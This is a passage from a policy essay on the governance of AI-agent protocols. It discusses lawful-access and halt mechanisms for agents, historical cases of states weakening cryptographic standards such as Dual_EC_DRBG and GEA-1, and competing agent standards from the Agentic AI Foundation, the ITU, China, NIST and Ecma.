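American and European officials review the programme jointly and have generally found that its safeguards work. The review published in 2019 counted about 71,000 leads passed to European authorities in just under three years, compared with about 9,000 in the previous two-year period. A lead is information that may help an investigation, so these numbers show heavy use of the programme but don't measure how many attacks it prevented.

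The reviewers also represent the two parties that wanted the agreement. Europol's separate data protection supervisors were more critical in 2011, finding that the Treasury's written requests were too vague for Europol to check properly and that Europol had relied partly on information given orally. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had gained access to Swift's network outside the agreement. Overseers watching the official searches could not have detected such access. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept it in place.

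### An inspection interface for agents

Suppose an agent protocol required every agent to hand over its instructions and recent messages when an authority sent a signed request, and to stop when the authority sent a signed halt command. A fraud investigator could then examine a suspicious agent in minutes. But an intruder who stole an authority's key could also inspect a hospital's agents, or halt them all. An agent also holds more than a phone line carries. It may have a company's contracts, passwords for several services, and a plan for what it will do next.

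Every government that adopted the protocol would receive the same function. One might use it to fight fraud and another to find out which citizens had asked their agents about emigrating. Companies that sell agents in both countries would build the function once and include it everywhere, much as Vodafone's Greek equipment contained functions Vodafone hadn't ordered.

The safest alternative is probably to leave access with the operator, the company that runs the agent, so that nobody outside it can log in. An authority sends the operator an order under the law of the operator's country, and the operator's staff check the order and provide the records. This is close to the first step of lawful interception. A standard could still specify the form of the order, including who is asking, under which law, for which records and until when.

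It would probably also be acceptable to the IETF. RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as the targeted delivery of a private communication to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or any recipient. An operator that hands over its own agent's records knows about the delivery, so the definition doesn't cover this case. The audit records that Kühlewind and Birkholz have proposed could supply the evidence without creating a new way to access the agent.

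This arrangement is slower and makes governments depend on the operator. A small company may have nobody on duty at night, and a dishonest one can delete records or warn its customer. A foreign prosecutor also has to go through the authorities in the operator's country, which can take months.

### Splitting the key

If records have to be available without the operator's cooperation, they can be encrypted so that several parties must combine their shares of a key to read them. A company might give one share to its regulator, one to a court and one to an independent auditor, and require any two. The table compares this with other arrangements. It uses invented probabilities of 5 per cent that thieves obtain each share and 90 per cent that each honest holder is available and willing to help.

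| Shares required | Chance that thieves can read the records | Chance that an honest investigator can |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |

Two of three looks better than a single key on both counts, but the calculation assumes that the holders are independent, which they may not be. If all three use the same software, one flaw could expose every share. If all three are in the same country, its government may be able to compel them all. Putting the shares in rival countries prevents that but gives some of those countries a veto. If Washington and Beijing each held one of two shares, neither could read the records alone, and they would be least likely to cooperate in the cases that mattered most to one of them. Splitting the key also protects only the stored records. Once two holders have decrypted a file, a thief can steal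 the decrypted copy, as the FBI's breach showed.

Halts could also require key shares, with two signatures needed instead of one. That would make a wrongful halt harder, but a harmful agent could keep running for several more hours if a second signatory had to be found at night.

### Recording each access

An authority should leave a trace whenever it reads records. The transparency logs proposed for agents' own actions could also record each inspection as a permanent entry, and an outside overseer could compare the entries with court-approved orders. In Athens, this comparison would have shown more than 100 taps, none with a warrant, provided that the equipment couldn't start a tap without making an entry.

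A log doesn't prevent misuse, and it helps little if the overseer answers to the government that misuses the access. The names in it can also serve as a target list, so the public log could contain only a hash and a date, with the names encrypted for the overseer. Governments could tell people about an inspection once secrecy was no longer needed, for example after a year, but some investigations last longer and security services often resist giving any notice.

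Storing records in the user's own country or region adds some protection, as Swift's move to Switzerland did, because a foreign government then has to request them. But running separate centres costs money, and an agent's work may leave records in six countries within an hour. Local storage also protects people only from foreign governments, and a rule that kept all records at home would give a dissident's own government access to them.

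## Who writes the rules, and how states and firms have bent them

ETSI publishes its interception specification, so a government or company can read what the interception function does before buying the equipment. States have also shaped standards in ways that other users couldn't see, or could see but not prevent. Capture means one state or a few firms control a standard or its operator and use that control for their own ends. They may weaken the standard, send enough people to a committee to steer it, or use the law against the organisation that runs the service.

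### Ciphers made weak for export

GSM, the mobile standard that European engineers developed in the 1980s, encrypts calls between the phone and the mast. It came with a cipher called A5/1 and a weaker one for export, A5/2, and the designers kept both secret. The design of A5/2 became public in August 1999, and Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke it the same month.

In 2003 the Israeli cryptographers Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed that A5/2, the export cipher, also weakened security in the countries that had kept the stronger A5/1 for themselves. A phone used the same key for both ciphers, so an attacker with a fake mast could make it switch briefly to A5/2, work out the key in less than a second, and use it to decrypt calls recorded under A5/1.

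Data connections on these networks used another secret cipher, GEA-1. Its 64-bit key allows 2⁶⁴ combinations, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle et al., 2021) shows that the cipher offers only about 40 bits of security. GEA-1 spreads the key over three registers. Two of these have 64 bits between them but can start in only 2⁴⁰ different states. An attacker can calculate the third register's outputs in advance, store them in a table, and look for a match while going through the states of the other two. A computer that tests a million states a second would finish in 13 days, compared with about 585,000 years for 2⁶⁴ states.

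The researchers generated a million random variants of the design and none was nearly as weak, so the weakness is very unlikely to be an accident. ETSI, whose experts had designed the cipher, then told reporters that they had followed export rules limiting its strength.

### A random-number generator with a hidden relation

Encryption also needs numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted and largely written. It uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, but working out the number from the two points is practically impossible.

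The generator keeps a secret number *s*. Writing *x*( ) for the first coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

- The output is *x*(*s* × *Q*), without its first 16 bits.
- The next secret number is *x*(*s* × *P*).

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives

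*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The first coordinate of this point is the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards, including encryption keys.

NIST published the two points without showing how the NSA had chosen them. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first, while nobody else can calculate it. NIST kept the generator until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revived the suspicion that the NSA had done this. Nobody has published *d* or proved that the NSA had it.

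Someone else did exploit the design, though. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced that *Q* with one that would have let them decrypt customers' connections. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015.

| Standard | Adopted | Outsiders published the weakness | Standards body withdrew or banned it |
|---|---|---|---|
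| A5/2 | Around 1989 | 1999 | 2007 |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | 2013 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2007 | 2014 |

Outsiders took a decade or more to expose the two secret ciphers and about a year to find the problem in the published generator. Publication did much less to speed up the repair, since NIST took another seven years to act. Bans were also slow to take effect. Beierle and colleagues found GEA-1 in phones, including the iPhone XR, that were released years after 3GPP had banned it.

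### The ciphers that national delegates refused

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power, and American delegates proposed them to ISO. ISO's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. In September 2017 Reuters reported that delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected the NSA of promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA dropped the weakest versions, but delegates still wanted a fuller explanation of the design. In April 2018, delegates meeting in Wuhan cancelled the project to standardize the ciphers.

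Nobody had found a practical attack on the full ciphers, and nobody has published one since. The delegates were judging the ciphers' designer by its record with Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO may have lost two good ciphers as a result, but the delegates' approach was reasonable because only the designer can tell a well-hidden weakness from no weakness.

The refusal was also incomplete, because later in 2018 ISO published both ciphers in a different committee's standards for radio tags, the chips that track goods in warehouses. A country that wants to keep a design out therefore has to watch every committee that might adopt it.

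NIST held an open competition for its own small-device standard, which drew 57 entries. In 2023 it chose Ascon, designed by a mostly Austrian team, and it published the final standard in 2025. A competition doesn't rule out a hidden weakness, but rival teams have a strong motive to look for one.

### New IP

From 2018 to 2020 an ITU focus group studied what networks would need by 2030. Its chairman, Richard Li, worked for Huawei's American research arm. In September 2019 Huawei, two state-owned phone companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to develop "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. They argued that the existing protocol couldn't connect easily to new satellite networks or guarantee the timing that remote surgery or holographic calls would require.

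The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that New IP would include a command that let a central part of the network cut off an address. Huawei replied that the work was purely technical and gave no government control. The IETF told the ITU that it saw no evidence that existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet the needs behind the proposal, and that a parallel design would harm interoperability. The United States and European governments also objected. Other ITU members could in theory have outvoted them, but the ITU normally decides technical questions by consensus. It never adopted New IP, though related ideas came back under other names.

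This dispute matters for agents because a safety standard would need, among other constraints, a way to cut off a harmful sender. The command might have helped against attacks that flood a website with traffic. But its sponsors included a government that already censors its own internet, and they had given few details of who could use the command and with what checks. A proposal to make agents stoppable would meet the same suspicion unless it first specified who could stop them and with what checks.

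### Counting papers and chairs

New IP led many Western officials to ask whether Chinese organisations were taking over the committees. The usual evidence is a count of leadership posts or documents. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted leadership posts in 2018. In 2020, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and IPlytics, a firm that sells patent data, each counted documents. That year the market research firm Strategy Analytics also scored 13 companies' work on 5G, based on how much they submitted, how much of it 3GPP approved and which posts they held.

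| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Chairs and vice-chairs of ITU groups working on 5G | Chinese organisations held 8 of 39, more than any other country |
| Nikkei | Documents on wired networks submitted to the ITU in 2019 | 830 from China, more than from South Korea, the United States and Japan together |
| IPlytics | Papers submitted to 3GPP on 5G | Huawei about 19,500, Ericsson 15,000, Nokia 11,500 |
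| Strategy Analytics | Overall contribution to 5G at 3GPP | Huawei came first overall, Ericsson had the most chairs and Nokia the highest approval rate |

These figures show a large Chinese presence but not control. A paper that corrects a typing error counts as much as one that proposes a new radio design, and a company can raise its total by splitting a proposal into several papers. The approval rate is a slightly better measure of success, though companies that submit only safe proposals will score well on it. Non-Chinese participants also hold 31 of the 39 posts.

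Nationality doesn't always predict votes either. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm and others backed LDPC. 3GPP chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control signals. When Chinese internet users learned in 2018 that Lenovo had supported LDPC in an early round, they accused the company of betraying its country, and its founder had to defend it in public. Lenovo had evidently voted in its own interests at first, but after the uproar a Chinese company might hesitate to do so again.

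3GPP's rules make it easier to block a proposal than to force one through. Members look for consensus, and a proposal put to a formal vote needs 71 per cent in favour to pass. Riccardo Nanni interviewed people working on mobile and internet standards for *The "China" question in mobile Internet standard-making* (2021) and found that Chinese companies had mostly worked within the existing bodies and their rules.

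The US government's attempt to isolate Huawei temporarily weakened the American position in standards bodies. In May 2019 the government restricted the transfer of American technology to the company. American firms weren't sure whether they could still discuss technical details at meetings Huawei attended, so some kept quiet or stayed away. In June 2020 the government clarified that they could take part.

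### Swift's owners, overseers and home country

Swift's member banks own it and choose its board. Their shareholdings depend on how much they use the network. The banks of each of the six countries with the most shares may together propose two directors. Those of each of the next ten countries may propose one, and the remaining countries share up to three seats, for a maximum of 25. Central banks oversee the network's security and reliability. The National Bank of Belgium leads this work with the other G10 central banks and the European Central Bank, and since 2012 a wider forum has included other central banks, such as those of China and India.

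None of these arrangements protected a member from disconnection when European law required it. The overseers don't decide on sanctions, and a Chinese or Indian central banker in the forum can't overrule a regulation that binds a Belgian company. Swift's legal seat in Belgium doesn't fully determine whom it disconnects, though. In 2018 it suspended Iranian banks under American pressure, even though EU law weighed against doing so.

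Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain such cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members want to join where most others already are. If a state has legal power over a hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can use that power, it can watch the traffic through the hub or deny others access. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The US Treasury's searches of Swift's records illustrate the panopticon effect, and the disconnections illustrate the chokepoint effect.

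Critics have questioned both how well this works and how long it lasts. In a 2021 volume that Daniel Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, contributors debated whether frequent use drives targets and even allies to build alternatives. Lars Gjesvik (2023) argues that the theory neglects the private companies that own the infrastructure and have interests of their own. Swift, for example, negotiated limits on the Treasury's searches and moved some of its data to Switzerland. But a company's interests can also lead it to comply quickly. Swift's owners needed access to American banks, which probably mattered more in 2018 than where Swift had its offices.

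### Eight American companies

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP and A2A, has eight top-tier members, all headquartered in the United States. Bucknall and colleagues list them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each top-tier member appoints one member of the foundation's governing board and one member of its technical committee. Companies in the tier below share a single board seat, and the remaining members have none. The charter caps the top tier at eight members, so a company in Paris or Shenzhen can't buy a top-tier membership while all eight are taken. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto raising the cap. Bucknall and colleagues found no such cap at two comparable foundations.

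MCP has its own leadership. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have the final say over the protocol, and only they can propose changes to its governance. One of them also chairs the foundation's technical committee. Everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight companies.

Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing this power, and they accept that it might improve security because a small group can impose a safer design quickly. But the same group could reject a safety feature that would cost its members' employers money, such as a rule that clients must refuse servers without authentication.

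Users who dislike MCP's direction can copy the specification and develop it separately. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a competitor could succeed now, because most companies that might back one already support MCP. That seems right for a European start-up but less certain for China, which has a huge domestic market and is writing national agent standards.

### What American law could reach

MCP has no counterpart to Swift's network. An agent's request goes straight to the server it's using, so an order to the foundation couldn't disconnect anybody. But the foundation and its parent, the Linux Foundation, are under American jurisdiction. In October 2024 the developers of the Linux operating system removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, on legal advice about sanctions. The Russians could still copy and use Linux, but they lost their official role in deciding what went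 into it.

American sanctions could similarly exclude a Chinese company's engineers from MCP's leadership, but the company could still use the published protocol. The chokepoints are instead the large cloud platforms, the payment networks and the companies that sell access to the most capable models. A standard can't remove dependence on these companies, but it can avoid adding to it by not requiring a single registry or certificate authority.

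A foundation can also move to another country. The organisation behind RISC-V, an open design standard for processors, incorporated in Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. If the Agentic AI Foundation did the same, foreign members might feel safer, but the eight companies that control it would still have to obey American law.

### How the IETF compares

The IETF chooses its leaders in a very different way. The table draws on Bucknall and colleagues' account.

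| | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the leaders | Member companies appoint nearly all of the foundation's; MCP's leaders join by invitation | A nominating committee of ten people, drawn by lot from active volunteers |
| Length of service | For life, for MCP's two lead maintainers | Mostly two-year terms |
| How the community can remove a leader | No procedure | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority of a randomly drawn committee |
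| Who can contribute | Anyone | Anyone |

A company can't buy a seat in the IETF's leadership, and a takeover is hard to plan because a lottery picks the ten members of the nominating committee. No more than two of them can have the same employer.

Anyone may take part in the IETF, but in practice it favours people whose employers pay for them to be there. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Some of this concentration is harmless, since experts write more drafts than newcomers. But large technology companies also pay engineers to take part full-time, which few charities or small firms can afford. Corinne Cath, who studied the IETF's culture, describes confrontational habits that discourage non-profit organisations.

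### The agentproto proposal

The July meeting in Vienna on agent communication, known as agentproto, brought Chinese and Western companies together. According to the IETF minutes, eight people presented the proposal: three from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. The affiliations in the minutes are provisional. Participants voted 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work, and most supported forming a group, but not with the proposed scope.

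While 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. Stephen Farrell worried that nobody had shown agents could safely pass around complicated authorisation information. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when they already had working methods.

The votes weren't binding, and the organisers moved the argument over scope to a new mailing list. A developer from MCP has proposed changes to the draft charter, which is a better sign than the votes because MCP's maintainers would have to adopt whatever the group produced. If they ignored the standard, it would probably go largely unused, as the OSI protocols did.

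### Agent standards at the ITU

The ITU has gone further on paper. In September 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, and the Nanjing Research Institute of Next-generation Artificial Intelligence submitted the *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). By August 2026 the work had a number, F.748.93, and a broader title, "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability". Management Company Elixir, a Ukrainian company, submitted a document that month. Its *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026) already calls the work a Recommendation, the ITU's term for a standard, but gives no approval date.

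The stated purpose of ITU's *AI Agents* is to let agents discover tasks and work together through shared task and message formats, which is close to what A2A does. The description mentions no identity check, human approval or revocation, so the standard seems to deal much more with connecting agents than with constraining them. Governments could require it in the software they buy, which would give it users it might not otherwise have.

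Only people with an ITU member's account can read the proposal, whereas anyone can read an IETF draft or a suggested change to MCP. After GEA-1 and Dual_EC_DRBG, that restriction is a drawback for any standard meant to provide security. Outsiders can examine a finished Recommendation, but by then it is harder to change.

In July, the ITU announced a separate focus group on agent identity. Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, reported that the group would develop frameworks to make agents recognisable, keep them within limits and make them accountable to the people they act for. The group first met in Paris on 30 November and plans to meet again in Geneva in January 2027.

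The ITU lists the focus group's co-chairs as Debora Comparin of the French company Thales and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, who represents Britain. The vice-chairs are Liangliang Zhang of Huawei and Sounil Yu of Knostic, an American security firm. No single country dominates the four. The focus group can't adopt standards itself, and its reports go to the ITU's security study group, where members decide what to do with them. Such groups can still have influence, as Network 2030 did when its work helped prepare the case for New IP. But Network 2030 also shows that chairing a group doesn't guarantee that members will adopt the result.

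### The 2026 conference in Doha

The ITU's member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November to set its priorities for the next four years. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that they agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support the development of international AI standards. They also promised to help developing countries build AI skills. The agreement gives the ITU political backing for work on agents but doesn't require any government or company to use the results.

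The United States had wanted a much narrower role for the ITU. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes an American proposal that would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the ITU's resolution on AI and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski calls modest the changes submitted by African, Arab and European states, by Australia, and by China jointly with India and Vietnam.

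This was a reversal for the United States. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (Canada and United States, 2022) was one of the drafts behind the 2022 resolution. In 2024 the United States proposed another resolution, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (Australia, Canada and United States, 2024).

Governments also brought an older argument about the internet to the conference. Some wanted to reopen the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border networks, while others wanted to end its long review. An attempt to revise the treaty in 2012 split the membership, with 89 states signing at that year's conference and 55 declining. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that African countries had proposed changes to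 the review two days before this year's meeting opened. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, argued in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (Internet Society, 2026) that the ITU shouldn't expand into internet standards and network design, which other bodies already handle well.

How the conference settled these disputes isn't yet public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement leaves out the details and that only authorised users can open the provisional texts. Of the 179 states that took part, 158 signed the final documents.

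Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, has led the ITU since 2023 and won a second term in Doha with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Washington supported her and, according to Convergencia Latina (2026), promised to fight any ITU move to regulate the internet. Her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese, and New IP failed during his term. The top post brings influence over staff and agendas, but neither country has been able to use it to override the other members.

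The ITU gives a vote to countries that have no seat at the Agentic AI Foundation and few engineers at the IETF. But the firms behind MCP and A2A can ignore its Recommendations wherever no government requires them. An ITU standard for agent identity therefore has a better chance of adoption if it specifies what a valid credential must prove and uses the existing protocols to carry the credential. That would give smaller states a say in the requirement without asking the firms to replace their software.

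## What happens when standards split

In 2001 researchers broke the encryption used by early Wi-Fi networks. China issued its own replacement, WAPI, in May 2003. Under WAPI, a laptop and a wireless access point each present a certificate, and a separate server checks both, which protects users against fake networks. The IEEE, the engineering association behind Wi-Fi, didn't finish its own fix until June 2004, so China had a sound technical reason to act.

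China also planned to require WAPI in every Wi-Fi device sold in the country. It disclosed the cipher only to about two dozen Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor. In March 2004 Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect in June. The US government called the rule a trade barrier, and in April China postponed it indefinitely.

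China then proposed WAPI as an international standard. It published the cipher in January 2006, but two months later the national standards bodies voting in ISO and the IEC rejected WAPI and accepted the IEEE's design. From 2009 China approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they supported WAPI too. The first iPhones that China Unicom sold, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and the next year's model supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI. Manufacturers paid for a second security system that few networks outside China used.

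### A treaty with two versions

Member states split over legal text at the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai, where they met to update the 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations. The new text included articles on spam and network security, and a non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in internet matters. Many African and Arab states supported the changes, as did China and Russia. The United States, Britain and others feared that governments would use the spam and security articles to justify censorship.

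Near the end of the conference, states voted 77 to 33 to recognise states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Some supporters had sanctions in mind. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty and 55 declined. The new version of the treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted it, while the 1988 version still governs their relations with the rest.

The dispute made later ITU proposals harder to agree on, but phone calls between the two groups went on as before because operators relied on contracts and technical standards that the conference hadn't changed. This is mildly encouraging for agents, because governments can disagree about the rules and still exchange traffic, provided that the message formats don't depend on settling the dispute.

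### Payment networks outside Swift

Russia began building its own financial messaging network, SPFS, in 2014, after Western politicians proposed disconnecting Russian banks from Swift over the annexation of Crimea. In early 2024 the Bank of Russia, which runs SPFS, counted 557 users, including 159 foreign organisations from 20 countries. The bank keeps the foreign users' names secret to protect them from sanctions and publishes little about message volumes. In 2020 SPFS carried about a fifth of the financial messages inside Russia. Since October 2023 Russian banks have had to use domestic channels for transfers within the country, so much of SPFS's later growth was compulsory.

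Foreign banks take a risk by joining SPFS. In June 2024 the EU forbade European companies operating outside Russia to connect to it, and that November the US Treasury warned that it might impose sanctions on foreign banks that joined.

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is much larger than SPFS and, unlike SPFS and Swift, also moves yuan between banks' accounts. Before CIPS opened in October 2015, banks relied mainly on Swift messages to clear cross-border yuan payments, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025). CIPS started with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants, according to China Daily. By the end of March 2026 it had 1,791 participants, 194 of them direct (FXC Intelligence, 2026). Swift has about 11,500 participants.

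| Period | Value of CIPS payments, trillion yuan | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 79.6 | +76% |
| 2022 | 96.7 | +21% |
| 2023 | 123.1 | +27% |
| 2024 | 175.5 | +43% |
| First half of 2025 | 90.2 | About 3% above half the 2024 total |

The annual figures come from China's central bank, except the last, which comes from Central Banking's *China’s cross-border clearing system expands to 189 countries*. Membership is a poor guide to how much banks use the system. CCPIT's *Growing use of RMB settlement reflects deepening China-Africa economic cooperation* (2026) reports that Standard Bank, the first African bank with direct access, handled just over $1 billion through CIPS in its first year. The whole system handles about $25 trillion a year.

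CIPS also depends partly on Swift. A direct participant can use CIPS's own messages, but an indirect one has to instruct a direct participant first and often does so over Swift. According to a widely repeated estimate from 2022, about 80 per cent of CIPS payments involved Swift messages. The share may have fallen since, but a reliable newer figure is hard to find. A bank that loses access to Swift can therefore keep using CIPS only if it has another way to send its instructions.

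### Did sanctions cause the growth?

For SPFS the answer is clearly yes, because Russia built it in response to a threat and expanded it when the threat came true. CIPS is harder to judge because its fastest recent growth came in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and growth slowed in 2022, the year of the largest disconnections.

Sanctions changed how Russia paid for its trade. In *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin and colleagues at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development used Russian customs records to show that the yuan's share of import invoices rose from 3 per cent in 2021 to about 20 per cent by the end of 2022. Beyond Russia, Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis found that countries were more likely to start using the yuan after their central banks agreed currency swaps with China's, a policy that began in 2009.

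China's own trade matters too. The yuan made up 52.9 per cent of the cross-border payments of China's companies and households in the first half of 2026, according to SAFE, the country's foreign exchange regulator. Sanctions probably explain most of the Russian business and a smaller part of the rest. The two causes are hard to separate because fear of future sanctions is one reason China promotes its currency.

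### China's seven documents on agents

The clearest sign of a split in agent standards is a Chinese series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026). The series has seven parts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes each of them, and the officials who presented the series on 26 June gave the same number. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counted eight documents in early June but listed only seven subjects.

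| Part | What it covers | Closest equivalent in MCP or A2A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Architecture | The roles of users, agents, registries and tools | Each protocol's own overview |
| 2. Identity code | How registrars form, assign and manage a unique code for each agent | None |
| 3. Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | OAuth logins, signed agent cards |
| 4. Description | How an agent states its abilities and updates them | A2A's agent card |
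| 5. Discovery | How agents find each other | The card's fixed web address, MCP's registry |
| 6. Interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within groups, or both | A2A's messages and tasks |
| 7. Tool calls | How agents use outside tools, and the data formats | MCP |

Suppose a factory in Suzhou wants its purchasing agent to hire a delivery company's agent. Both operators first register their agents with an identity service, which verifies each agent, opens an account for it, and issues it a code and credentials. The delivery agent publishes a description of what it can do. The purchasing agent finds the delivery agent through a discovery service, and the two must authenticate each other before exchanging anything about the delivery. If the delivery agent later misbehaves, the identity service can suspend or revoke its account.

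The Chinese series goes further than MCP and A2A on identity and stopping, at least on paper, because those two protocols leave most of this to whoever uses them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also describes access control at every stage, but it does not mention spending limits or human approval. A registrar also cannot tell from an identity code whether an agent's model has changed since registration.

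The "Z" in the number marks the series as guidance, which companies may ignore. At the June press conference, reported in Yicai's *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系* (2026), an official said that guidance could accommodate several technical approaches while the industry was young. The government plans to make the identity-code standard mandatory later, and is preparing further standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them. If the code becomes mandatory, foreign companies might need a Chinese registration to serve Chinese customers.

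The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting. More than 70 organisations took part by the official count, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur, though Science and Technology Daily reports more than 30. The drafters built a prototype, and over 50 companies were running pilots in June.

A policy of 8 May 2026 supports the series. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued it to promote AI agents and regulate their use. The policy calls for implementing key national standards, including agent interconnection protocols. PlusStd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the identity-code document to 22 May, two weeks later.

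The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology argues that MCP and A2A don't fully meet the industry's needs and that no international consensus has formed around them. But Chinese companies still work with the international bodies. Huawei and Tencent use A2A, and in May engineers from China Telecom, Huawei and the network company H3C submitted *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) to the IETF.

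### The American initiative

The United States has no national agent protocol. In February, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) to support industry-written standards and open-source protocols and to fund research on agent identity. In its launch announcement, NIST warned that a lack of trust and interoperability could produce a "fragmented ecosystem". The initiative also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which gives other governments a reason to want their own standards.

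White House adviser Sihao Huang argued for openness at a summit in India that month. He said that closed national versions of the internet had never reached the scale of the web, and that open protocols had enriched both Silicon Valley and the rest of the world (Digital Watch, *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). History mostly supports him. France's Minitel had millions of users at home but few abroad. But China has a much larger home market than France, so a Chinese agent standard could do well without foreign users.

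So far the initiative has produced questions and advice. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task and how to revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November, however, the project to demonstrate working solutions was still being planned.

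In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* advised companies to give agents their own credentials instead of employees' passwords, and to build on existing standards such as OAuth. It also warned that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Booth (2026) continued the series in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NIST centre behind the initiative has lost two directors since April and has no permanent one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

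### NLIP and Europe

Ecma International, the Geneva organisation behind the JavaScript standard, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most standards require both sides to use the same data structure, whereas NLIP lets them exchange ordinary language. Each side's AI model converts the text into whatever its own system needs. A message must contain the content, its format (such as text) and a subformat (such as English). It may also carry other parts, including a token identifying the sender.

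NLIP has no fixed equivalent of A2A's tasks or agent cards, though a message can carry them. Its developers present it as a layer above MCP and A2A, and offer three increasingly strict security profiles. In tests by some of the same developers, it handled a simple exchange 8.4 to 9.6 times as fast as A2A's official kit on two computers. When the software reused its connections, NLIP was 1.27 to 2.75 times as fast. The timings exclude the AI models' own work, which usually takes much longer, so few users would notice the difference. The agent framework AG2 added NLIP in April 2026, but it is unclear how many of its users have turned it on.

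Although Ecma is based in Europe, NLIP isn't a European standard in the legal sense. The official members of the committee that wrote it were mostly American companies and universities. The three European standards bodies that the EU recognises have concentrated their AI work on safety and security requirements for AI systems in general. None appears to have published a protocol for connecting agents.

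The efforts overlap most in the routine work of describing agents, passing messages and calling tools, and differ most over identity. The Chinese series relies on registrars, while A2A and MCP rely mostly on domain names and OAuth. NLIP uses whichever token the two sides choose. New groups do not always add to the division. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than one might expect between the agent work of the two main internet and web standards bodies.

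### Can agents translate for themselves?

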